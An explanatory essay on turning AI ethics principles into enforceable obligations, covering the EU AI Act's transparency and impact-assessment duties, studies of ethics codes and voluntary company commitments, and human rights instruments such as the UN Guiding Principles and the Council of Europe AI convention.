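# Translating ethical principles into enforceable obligations for AI developers

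## What ethical principles, laws and standards each do

Over the past decade, governments, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Most endorse principles such as fairness, safety, transparency or respect for human rights. These statements alone don't give anyone the power to make a company comply; that power comes from law. Technical standards, risk management frameworks and a company's own procedures sit between the law and an engineer's daily work.

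A principle is a general statement of a value, such as fairness, that names no act, test or consequence. An obligation, or duty, requires a named party to do or avoid something, with a legal consequence if that party fails. *From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) takes this distinction from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On his account, a right is a ground for a duty, so somebody must bear that duty, whereas principles "leave their subjects unspecified" and prescribe actions only in very general terms.

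### The main statements of principle

In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Under the first four of its five principles, AI should bring widely shared and environmentally sustainable prosperity; respect the rule of law, human rights, democracy and values such as fairness and privacy; be transparent and explainable; and be robust, secure and safe. The fifth holds the people and organisations behind AI accountable for how it works. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and 2024 and now counts 47 adherents. The Recommendation has no legal force, but it is a political commitment that the OECD expects adherents to do their best to carry out.

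In November 2021, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a longer text, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It starts from four values (human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies) and derives ten principles from them. Several match the OECD's, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Others go beyond the OECD's to cover proportionality, sustainability, human oversight, public literacy about AI, and governance in which many groups take part. Member states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", but UNESCO asks them to report on the measures they have taken, generally every four years, according to its working document *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*.

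The third text matters most for European law. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had appointed, presented guidelines for "trustworthy AI" after more than 500 comments on a draft. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the group's seven requirements:

- **Human agency and oversight.** People can make informed decisions about a system and keep proper oversight of it.
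- **Technical robustness and safety.** The system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance.** Developers protect personal data, look after its quality and control who has access to it.
- **Transparency.** People know that they are dealing with an AI system, learn its capabilities and limits, and get explanations suited to them.
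- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all, regardless of disability.
- **Societal and environmental well-being.** The system benefits all human beings, including future generations, and is environmentally friendly.
- **Accountability.** Somebody answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people harmed can get redress.

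The group called these "requirements", but they are principles in the sense used here, because ignoring one has no consequence. In July 2020 the group added a checklist that developers and deployers could use to assess themselves.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 AI ethics documents, nearly nine in ten of them published after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. On closer reading, the documents shared little beyond this vocabulary. Under "transparency", some called on companies to disclose source code, and others to disclose a system's limits, its use of data, or who had invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit groups mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

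As of 2019, the 84 documents rarely defined responsibility, which is a problem for anyone hoping to enforce them. They assigned it variously to developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry". Only three addressed developers or designers as their audience, while 24 addressed the issuer's own staff or members and 13 named no audience. Yilma reports that an inventory kept by the organisation Algorithm Watch had reached 173 guidelines by January 2024, and that their drafters seldom engaged with one another's work.

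### The layers between a value and a developer's work

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) describes how high-level principles are translated into mid-level norms and then into low-level requirements. Mittelstadt argues that no one can simply deduce a lower level from a higher one, because the right translation depends on the technology, the setting and local norms. Each step involves a value judgement that needs its own justification. Near-universal support for "transparency" therefore does not settle how large the notice on a chatbot should be, or whether a notice is the right measure.

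In AI governance the steps correspond to six layers. They differ in who writes them and in whether a developer has to follow them.

| Layer | What it contains | Who writes it | Does it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | A value, in general terms | International bodies, governments, expert groups, companies | No |
| Statute | Duties and the consequences of breach | Legislatures | Yes |
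| Technical standard | How to do or test something | Standards bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization | Normally no, though a law or a contract can give it weight |
| Voluntary risk management framework | A method for finding, measuring and handling risks | Public agencies and industry bodies | No, unless a law or contract refers to it |
| Company procedure | Who in the company does what, and when | The company | It binds staff; outsiders can rarely enforce it |
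| Evidence | Test results, logs, design records | The developer or an outside tester | It is a record, not a rule |

The best-known voluntary framework is the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, roles and objectives. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) notes that an organisation can be certified against this standard. The certificate applies to the management system, so a company with exemplary policies could hold one and still ship a biased product. A buyer who wants to know about the product also has to ask for the test results.

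Some instruments fit in more than one row. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires providers of high-risk systems (those that carry its fullest duties because of their use or the product they are part of) to run a risk management system and a quality management system. These providers therefore have a legal duty to have a company procedure. Irigoyen and colleagues compare the Act's duties for such systems with the Expert Group's seven requirements and find them closely aligned. Human oversight, data governance, transparency and robustness reappear in their list under much the same names, but societal and environmental well-being does not, a reminder that legislatures choose which values to write into law.

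Official guidelines and codes of practice often accompany a statute. Guidelines explain how an authority interprets the law, and a code of practice describes one way to comply with it. Lawyers rank both below the statute. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, the Act's transparency rules are binding, the Commission's guidelines interpret them but are not binding, and the code of practice is voluntary, so even a company that signs and follows it has no conclusive proof of compliance.

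### The six parts of an enforceable obligation

An authority can enforce a duty on a developer only if the duty specifies who owes it and to whom, what act it requires, the threshold at which it applies, what counts as proof, and the consequence of a breach. The principle that AI should be transparent leaves nearly all of this open. The OECD's version says that "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in a system's life, should provide meaningful information "appropriate to the context", with one stated aim being to make people aware that they are interacting with AI. This wording is part of a political commitment, so it did not need to be more specific.

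The EU AI Act turns that aim into a duty. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) (available on the European Commission's *Article 50* page) has required companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine.

The provider, which is the Act's word for the developer, owes the duty. The maker of an underlying general-purpose model does not owe it merely because somebody else has built a chatbot on that model. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that such models fall outside Article 50, though the guidelines encourage their makers to help. If a software company builds a hospital's booking assistant on a large AI laboratory's model and markets the assistant under its own name, the software company owes the duty.

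The duty in Article 50(1) protects people who interact directly with the system, whether consumers, professionals or anyone else. It does not extend to people whose data a system processes in the background. For example, it does not cover someone whose loan application an algorithm scores without any conversation, even if the result matters a great deal to them.

The provider must design and develop the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI. Because the duty concerns the product's design, a line in the terms of service would be a poor way to meet it. Article 50(5) also requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, meet accessibility rules, and reach the person no later than the first interaction.

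The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI applies only to interactive systems. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this means a genuine two-way exchange, which rules out a tool that merely collects data or sends automated responses. The provider does not have to disclose the use of AI if it is obvious, in the circumstances, to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The provider has to judge what such a person would notice. The Commission wants this exception read narrowly, because each use of it leaves people without the information, but most disputes will probably still arise here. A telephone voice that passes for human clearly has to be disclosed, but it is harder to decide whether a cartoon assistant with a robot's name on a shopping site is obviously AI. Systems that the law authorises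 for detecting or investigating crime are exempt, unless the public uses them to report an offence.

The duty is least specific about proof of compliance. Companies that sign the code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content can point to it when an authority asks how they comply, but the code does not cover the chatbot notice. For that notice, the European Commission leaves providers to choose adequate measures themselves, taking account of its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The guidelines appeared on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty took effect. A careful provider might write a procedure under which no chatbot goes live until a tester has seen the notice on the opening screen, and then keep the dated test record. The procedure and the record belong to the bottom two layers of the table, company procedures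 and evidence.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, are mainly responsible for enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible only for certain systems, chiefly those where one company supplies both the system and the general-purpose model underneath. A laboratory's own chatbot would normally come under the AI Office, and a start-up's chatbot built on another company's model would normally come under a national authority.

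This precision makes the legal duty narrower than the principle. Barata Mir (2025), in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, quotes a broad description of transparency from one of the Act's introductory recitals. It includes traceability, explainability, telling people that they are dealing with AI, informing deployers about a system's capabilities and limits, and informing affected people of their rights. Article 50(1) covers only telling people that they are dealing with AI. A company could fully meet this duty by putting a notice on a chatbot whose answers nobody can explain. Other articles cover some of the remaining items, mostly for high-risk systems, and Article 50(6) leaves those duties in place. A company's claim to "meet the transparency requirement" is therefore unclear unless it names the article.

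### Why the law keeps developers and deployers apart

The developer, or provider, builds an AI system or model and supplies it. The deployer uses the system in its own work, as an employer does with a hiring tool. Laws separate the two because the developer decides how the system works but often cannot foresee every use, while the deployer knows the use and the people affected but usually cannot change how the system works.

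Synthetic images show why it would not make sense to give one party every duty. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way so that it can be detected as AI-generated. Only the provider can build such marking into the generator. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, meaning content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The provider cannot know whether a given image will end up in a satirical magazine or a forged political endorsement, but the organisation publishing it can. A deployer also cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark because, as the Commission points out, viewers must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools.

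Provider and deployer are roles, and one company can hold both. The Act's definition of a provider also includes anyone who has a system developed and then puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A bank that commissions a chatbot from a contractor and launches it under the bank's brand is therefore a provider, even if no one at the bank wrote any code. Someone is a deployer only if they use the system professionally. The Act covers a person who regularly earns money by making and posting deepfakes, but not someone who makes one for fun and posts it. When an advertising agency uses an AI system, the deployer is the agency, not the designer who typed the prompt.

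Dividing the work also makes developers and deployers depend on each other for information. To oversee a hiring tool, a deployer needs the developer to explain what the tool does badly. The developer, in turn, needs deployers to report faults that appear in use so that it can correct them. This is why there are duties to pass information along the supply chain. Without them, each side could truthfully claim that the other had the missing facts.

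## Why a principle cannot be enforced as written

In medicine, general principles do influence what professionals do. Medical ethics has four classic ones: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The Expert Group built its guidelines on a similar set (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), so it was reasonable to hope that AI principles would work as well as the medical ones. Mittelstadt argues that this hope is misplaced, in four steps:

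1. A principle does not tell anyone what to do in a given case. Somebody has to interpret it, and decide what gives way when it conflicts with another principle.
2. Medicine manages this because doctors share an aim, inherit well-developed professional norms, have proven methods for turning principles into practice, and answer to courts and professional bodies.
3. AI development has none of these four supports.
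4. Agreement on principles therefore does not guarantee ethical AI, and may hide deep disagreement about what the principles require.

The third step describes AI development as it was in 2019. Some of it is now out of date.

### The four differences from medicine, in 2026

Doctors and patients broadly share one goal, the patient's health. Professional codes and regulation reinforce this with fiduciary duties that oblige doctors to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. A company that builds a pricing system for insurers serves the insurers, while the people whose premiums the system sets may have opposing interests, and the company owes its fiduciary duties mainly to its shareholders.

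In 2019 Mittelstadt wrote that no unified legal framework set out clear fiduciary duties towards users, and that the principled approach could count as a success if AI ethics produced one. The EU AI Act has not filled this gap. It is a unified framework, but it imposes specific duties rather than a general duty to act in users' interests. A company that must disclose that users are talking to a chatbot, for instance, can still design the chatbot to push the most expensive product. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) gives a hint of whose interests get attention. It studied the instruction files that programmers write for AI coding agents, which write and change software largely on their own. Where those files touched on ethics, they mostly concerned developers, maintainers and community members, and seldom end users or society. This is partly to be expected, since the files exist to guide work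 on the code.

Medicine's norms took a long time to develop, often in response to disasters. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the US Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history. The two big professional associations in computing, the ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) and the IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers), have codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt found them short, theoretical and lacking in specific advice.

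Companies also choose their own vocabulary. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) searched 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website up to July 2025. Only 16, or 3.8%, used the word "ethics" or a variant. In 2024, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "ethics" seven times. This suggests that the people who write ethics guidelines and the people who build the systems are not working from the same norms, although safety is also a principle and a word count can't show how a company behaves.

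Since 2019 a new difficulty has appeared, because professional norms guide people and people no longer make all the choices. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, point out that a coding agent asked to add a feature also determines how long the feature keeps user data, whether personal data goes into the logs, and whether a new screen works for blind users. These look like technical details, and a developer may approve the whole change without noticing them.

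Medicine also has institutions that work out what its principles mean. Doctors usually follow hospital policies, precedents and ethics committee rulings, which already take the principles into account, rather than reasoning from "beneficence" at the bedside. Methods for applying principles to AI have multiplied since Mittelstadt wrote. For example, Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, describes European Commission guidance from 2021 that lists 63 tasks across a system's life. But such approaches specify what developers should do and leave them to decide how. *Ethics by Configuration* found that agents' instructions do include ethical principles, but mostly where someone could state them as concrete requirements, such as getting approval before committing code or adding text descriptions to images. There is still little proof that a developer who follows one of these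 methods ends up with a more ethical product.

Accountability has changed the most. In 2019 a developer who ignored an ethics code faced few sanctions outside areas such as data protection. A provider that breaches the AI Act now risks a heavy fine. Such fines fall on companies, though, and most countries do not license individual software engineers as they do doctors, so an engineer whom the ACM expels can carry on working. Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police. The EU instead placed its duties on companies, which fits another of Mittelstadt's proposals, that AI ethics should address businesses as well as individuals.

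### Five ways a principle falls short

Writing a principle in more detail does not necessarily make it enforceable. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. These commitments are more detailed than a typical ethics declaration, but they still fail in several of the ways a principle can.

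One reason a principle cannot be enforced as written is that people disagree about what its words mean. In their voluntary commitments to the White House, AI companies committed to "protecting children". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) observes that this could mean stopping a model from generating images of child abuse, or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. Philosophers call ideas such as fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", because reasonable people with different political and moral beliefs will read them differently. Laws contain contested words too, and lawyers can argue for days about what a "reasonably well-informed" person would notice. But a court or regulator has the authority to end the argument, which Moraes calls closure, whereas each company can keep its own reading of an ethics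 principle.

Principles can also conflict. Privacy and fairness appear together on most lists, but a developer may have to choose between them. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise during training so that nobody can tell from the finished model whether a particular person's data was used. The noise tends to obscure small groups more than large ones, so the model may serve minorities worse. Moraes cites research suggesting that strict versions of both goals are incompatible in any model that is still usefully accurate. A list of principles does not help a hospital decide how much of one to give up for the other. Constitutional courts handle such conflicts with the proportionality test, under which a limit on a right must serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary.

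A third failure is that nobody in particular owes the duty. Suppose a coding agent writes customers' health details into a log file. This clearly violates the principle of privacy, but responsibility could lie with the developer who approved the change, perhaps as one of hundreds of lines, the employer that set up the agent, or the AI laboratory that trained its underlying model. Cheong and colleagues advise software teams to decide beforehand which choices an agent must refer to a human, and to record who approved what. That is sensible, but it shows how much a team has to add before "respect privacy" applies to anyone.

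An obligation needs a threshold even when it is clear what must be done and who must do it. The companies that signed the White House commitments promised "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and said they would draw on independent experts. But the commitments set no minimum amount of testing. A company that hired two outside experts for a week and one that hired fifty for three months could both claim to have kept the promise.

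Lastly, the commitments themselves include no penalty for breaking them, which may be why companies sign them so readily. According to Mittelstadt, a developer gives up nothing by signing a code without enforceable obligations and can immediately improve its reputation.

### Do codes and promises change behaviour?

A principle without legal force might still work if developers let it guide their decisions. The ACM says that its code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions, and McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. They told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the other half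 that it rested on the ACM code, showing them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, drawn mostly from real cases and online forums, and for each chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a developer could finish work at home by copying company data to a personal hard drive. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code said they would copy the data, as did six of the 56 who did not. Excluding students who had barely looked at the code did not change the result.

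The experiment measured only what people said they would do, and its groups may have been too small to reveal a modest effect. The comparison group had also just heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the study compared the code with a general reminder, not with no reminder at all. Earlier experiments outside software gave mixed results, with several finding that codes reduced unethical choices. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may explain why results varied. It found that a code had a discernible effect only when an organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it.

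Knowing about a real case might work better. One dilemma, about software that cheats a test, resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and 19 of the students recognised the story. None of the 19 said they would write the software, a significant difference from the other students (p = .013). However, students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more careful people.

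Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment directly. The closest later test looked at actual work. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them on a university training course, build an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability from job applications. Some received representative training data. The rest received skewed data with no comment, with a reminder that algorithms can be biased, or with the reminder and a simple guide to correcting the skew.

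The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less erratic rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most did not follow it, and their algorithms turned out worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Better data helped most. This is an argument for duties that require something specific about the data, and for checking compliance, because advice alone, even good technical advice, did not help most of the engineers who received it.

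Companies might take a public promise to a government more seriously than engineers take a code of ethics. Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 companies that signed them on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

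| Item scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Reporting what the model can do | 16 of 16 companies |
| Sharing non-public risk information with government | 2 of 16 companies |
| Helping citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 companies |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% average |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% average |
| Protecting model weights | 23% average |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. The score for marking content is high partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. For the item on model weights, Wang and colleagues give 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir scores zero in the summary but gets full marks in the detailed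 table.

These scores measure what companies disclose, not what they do. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. The scorers' disagreements may be the most telling result. Two researchers separately judged each of the 480 company-and-question pairs from the same public documents and agreed on 363. They had to discuss the other quarter to settle on an answer, in large part because the commitments were vague. A regulator trying to prove a breach would face the same vagueness, and the company's lawyers would dispute its reading.

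Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been fulfilled, fit each company's role, and let the public check the results. Some signatories had promised to protect model weights even though they largely did not develop models.

### Three replies

Principles that cannot be enforced as written can still shape legislation. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) points to the European Expert Group. The Commission's early proposals for AI legislation based the legal duties for high-risk systems on the group's seven requirements, most of which reappear in the AI Act. On this view, principles are mainly addressed to the legislature and succeed through the law that follows.

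Stix attributes the guidelines' influence on policy to the way the group worked. Its members came from several sectors, and it took public comments on a draft, then tested its checklist through surveys and 50 day-long interviews with companies. It also supplied methods for putting the requirements into practice. Stix therefore recommends that anyone drafting principles survey the technology and existing law beforehand, involve many kinds of people, and provide tools for implementation. The case is a counterexample to the claim that principles are empty, but it is weaker evidence that these recommendations work. Stix chose the guidelines because they had influenced policy, and a Commission already planning a law might have used any serious text it had. Stix also concedes that clear cases of principles changing government policy are "few and far between".

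A different reply accepts that principles need interpreting and tries to make the interpretation methodical. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, worked out a procedure for defence ministries. An independent board, with members from the armed forces, suppliers, civil society and humanitarian organisations, takes three steps:

- **Mapping the system's life.** The board divides it into stages, from procurement to retirement, and notes who is accountable at each stage and what could go wrong.
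- **Interpreting each principle by its purpose.** This is how courts often read treaties. The board asks what values a principle protects and writes requirements that protect them at each stage.
- **Balancing.** The board decides which principle prevails under which conditions, and how strictly the organisation must meet each requirement.

Taddeo and colleagues use the example of a principle of "justified and overridable uses" of AI. They suggest that a board might turn it into three conditions that a project must meet before moving from procurement to design: an analysis of the ethical risks and how to reduce them, a cost-benefit analysis showing that any intrusion on rights is proportionate, and a procedure for a human to override the system. When balancing competing considerations, the board might tolerate a supplier's secrecy about a system that manages supplies but not about one that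 controls weapons.

The procedure fills several of the gaps by naming accountable parties, specifying actions and setting thresholds. It also removes the temptation for a company to pick whichever reading of a principle suits it. But the example is hypothetical, and the procedure specifies no consequence for a breach. Taddeo and colleagues admit that the effort is futile if the institution does not adopt and respect the results.

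Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, object to the usual demand to translate principles into practice. They criticise people who want clear, actionable rules to speed up adoption or win public trust, and people who would hand the problem to ethics "experts". They argue that both approaches reduce ethics to another technical specification. They want the people who build a system to reflect on it with those who know most about the matter at hand, using shared platforms that help them work out what a principle means in context.

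This puts them partly at odds with Taddeo and colleagues, who fear that an institution will otherwise leave hard moral decisions to employees who lack the time or training to make them. Both worries seem justified. An outside board can produce requirements that engineers follow without understanding, and an engineer reflecting alone under a deadline will probably make little progress.

Some recent evidence supports Herzog and Blank. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, in settings including law enforcement, companies and survivor support. They conclude that the apparent gap between principle and practice arises because institutions and professions lead people to recognise some issues as ethical problems and overlook others. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field can't settle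 the matter, but if the conclusion is right, even a perfectly drafted rule will miss any harm its drafters did not recognise.

This objection gives legislatures a reason to combine specific rules with duties to investigate. A law can require a developer to look for risks beyond a fixed list, consult the people affected and record its reasons. An authority can check that the developer took those steps, but it can't easily check whether the developer thought hard about what it found, so developers may comply only on paper.

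## Turning human rights into duties for companies

Human rights seem a firmer starting point than ethical principles. Treaties set them out, and courts have spent decades deciding what privacy or equal treatment requires in particular cases, so a company can't simply pick the reading that suits it. But human rights treaties bind states. A person can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights for spying on them unlawfully, but can't take a company there because its software wrongly turned them down for a job. A note in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from two European standards bodies, describes international agreements as "directed primarily at states", with goals to which "all organizations can aspire", so for companies these goals are still only principles.

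### How rights law reaches a company

States must respect human rights and protect people from abuses by others, including companies. They provide this protection mainly by passing and enforcing laws, such as those against discrimination. If a state fails to act, the victim's human rights claim is against the state, and the company is liable only if it broke an existing national law.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies directly. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, drafted them as the UN's special representative. They restate governments' duty to protect human rights, add a corporate responsibility to respect them, and call for remedies when either is not met. Ruggie chose the word "responsibility" because international law placed no general duty on companies. No court can enforce this responsibility,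 but it applies to every company, whatever its size. Companies should avoid infringing people's rights and deal with any harm they are involved in, even where the local government doesn't enforce its own laws.

A statute can turn companies' responsibility to respect human rights into a legal duty. France did so in 2017 with a law that requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious abuses in their own work and that of their suppliers. A court can order a company to comply, and victims can sue for damages. The EU followed in 2024 with a directive on corporate due diligence. But in December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to delay it until July 2029 and to limit it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU.

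These laws suit clothing and mining better than AI because they focus mostly on suppliers. Beyond a company's own operations and its suppliers, the EU directive covers little more than the distribution, transport and storage of products. A large AI developer would have to check how its contractors treat the workers who label its training data, but generally not what customers do with the finished model, which is where much of the harm from AI arises. A start-up with 200 staff would be too small to be covered, even if it had millions of users.

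### Human rights due diligence, step by step

The Guiding Principles ask companies to carry out human rights due diligence. A company doing this looks for risks to other people, whereas in ordinary due diligence it looks for risks to itself, such as a hidden debt in a firm it wants to buy.

Suppose a software company sells a city a model that ranks people on benefits by how likely they are to be committing fraud. The city investigates those at the top of the list and suspends their payments in the meantime. Once the company has publicly committed itself to respecting human rights, it would take four steps:

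1. **Assess the harm.** The company works out whom the model could affect and which rights are at stake, here social security, privacy and freedom from discrimination. It should consult people on benefits, or groups that represent them, as well as the city that is paying for the product.
2. **Act on the findings.** A company that causes harm should stop. One that contributes to it, for example by training a model on records from years of over-investigating one neighbourhood, should stop contributing and use its influence to reduce the harm that remains. If the company is linked to the harm only through a customer, it should still use its influence. This company could refuse to sell the model unless the contract says that no payment stops before a caseworker has reviewed the file.
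3. **Track the results.** The company checks how many people the model wrongly flags, who they are, and how many win their appeals.
4. **Report.** The company publishes enough for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate.

A company that has caused or contributed to harm should also help put it right. The steps then start again, because the model, the city's procedures and the people on benefits all change.

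Under the Guiding Principles, companies should start with the most severe harms, because they can't fix everything at once. Severity depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and whether anyone can restore those people to a position at least as good as before. Eight weeks without income is grave for somebody with no savings. The city can pay back the missing money, but it can't easily undo an eviction.

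The UN human rights office explained in a 2012 guide that a harm can count as severe on any one of these three grounds. A company therefore can't dismiss a grave harm because it affects only 50 people. Likelihood also matters, but severity takes priority. Many corporate risk registers instead multiply severity by likelihood, so a rare catastrophe can rank the same as a frequent nuisance.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

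The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states. It is separate from the EU and includes the European Court of Human Rights. In September 2024, the Council opened for signature what it describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to adopt measures that protect dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability wherever people develop or use AI.

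Its most concrete articles deal with remedies and risk. Parties must ensure that people affected by an AI system's decision can get enough information to contest it and can complain to an authority. They must also adopt measures to find and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must consider how severe and probable the impacts are, and include monitoring and record-keeping. Each party must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

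Nearly all these articles begin "Each Party shall", so the duties fall on governments. How far they reach a company depends on whether it is acting on behalf of a public authority. The convention fully covers companies that are, which would include a contractor that runs the fraud model for the city. For all other private activity, a party can either apply the convention's own principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

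Each party has to declare which option it has chosen for private companies. The declarations are in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*. Ukraine chose other measures. The EU said it would apply the convention's obligations to companies by implementing the AI Act, and that other EU laws might contribute. The convention therefore doesn't give companies selling AI in the EU a second list of duties.

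As of December 2026, the convention is not in force. According to the Council of Europe, it can take effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and a further wait of at least three months. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, but signing does not count as ratification. The Council of Europe lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, and the EU is not a member state. Even if four more ratifications arrived before the end of December, the convention could not take effect until April 2027.

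When it does, enforcement will be mild. Parties will report to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. The convention sets no fines and creates no court, so a person harmed by an AI system will still depend on national law.

### HUDERIA, a method for assessing the impact

A duty to assess risks to human rights is of little use to a developer who doesn't know how. The Council of Europe has published a method called HUDERIA, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, the method has four elements: analysing the risks in the system's context, engaging with the people affected, assessing the impacts, and planning how to reduce them. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page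 explains that the method uses the familiar ideas of scale and scope, along with probability and reversibility.

The context analysis is the most developed part. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) provides questions with examples, several of which fit the fraud model closely:

- **How many people will the system affect?** The examples run from a chatbot at a charity with 60 employees to an identity platform that controls access to welfare for more than 50 million people.
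- **Will it particularly affect people in vulnerable situations?** The example is a tool that social workers use to decide who gets benefits.
- **Do the sector or its data contain patterns of discrimination?** If they do, the assessor asks how likely the system is to repeat or amplify them.
- **Could something other than an AI system meet the need?** The assessor compares the risks and benefits of the alternatives, including existing procedures.

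The question about alternatives could change a project the most, because it comes before anyone has built anything. The city might find that a letter asking people to confirm their income catches most errors without ranking anybody.

HUDERIA has no legal force. The Council of Europe says it is not an aid to interpreting the convention or a means of implementing it, and that its questions are neither best practice nor minimum standards. Companies and governments may use whichever parts they like. This flexibility probably made it easier for 46 states to approve, but it means a company can't fail a HUDERIA assessment. A legislature that wanted to enforce the method would have to choose some of the questions, require answers, and decide which answers should stop a project.

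### The AI Act's assessment falls on deployers

The EU AI Act does make one kind of rights assessment compulsory. The Commission's original proposal had no such duty. The European Parliament added it after critics objected, according to Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. Article 27 now requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. ("Fundamental rights" is the EU's usual term for the human rights in its own Charter.)

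The duty to carry out this assessment falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Developers and most private deployers don't have this duty. For example, a supermarket chain that uses AI to sort job applications doesn't need to do an assessment, even though hiring tools count as high-risk.

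The Act also classifies a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Once the high-risk rules apply, the city in the example would have to carry out the assessment. It would describe how, for how long and how often it will use the fraud model, which groups the model may affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. It would also explain how staff will oversee the model and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The city would then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

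The city, as deployer, is well placed to describe what happens to a family when payments stop, but it does the assessment after the company has finished the design. If the result is bad, the city's most useful response is to refuse to buy the system or demand changes before signing. Article 27 specifies what the city must describe but sets no level of harm at which it must reject the system.

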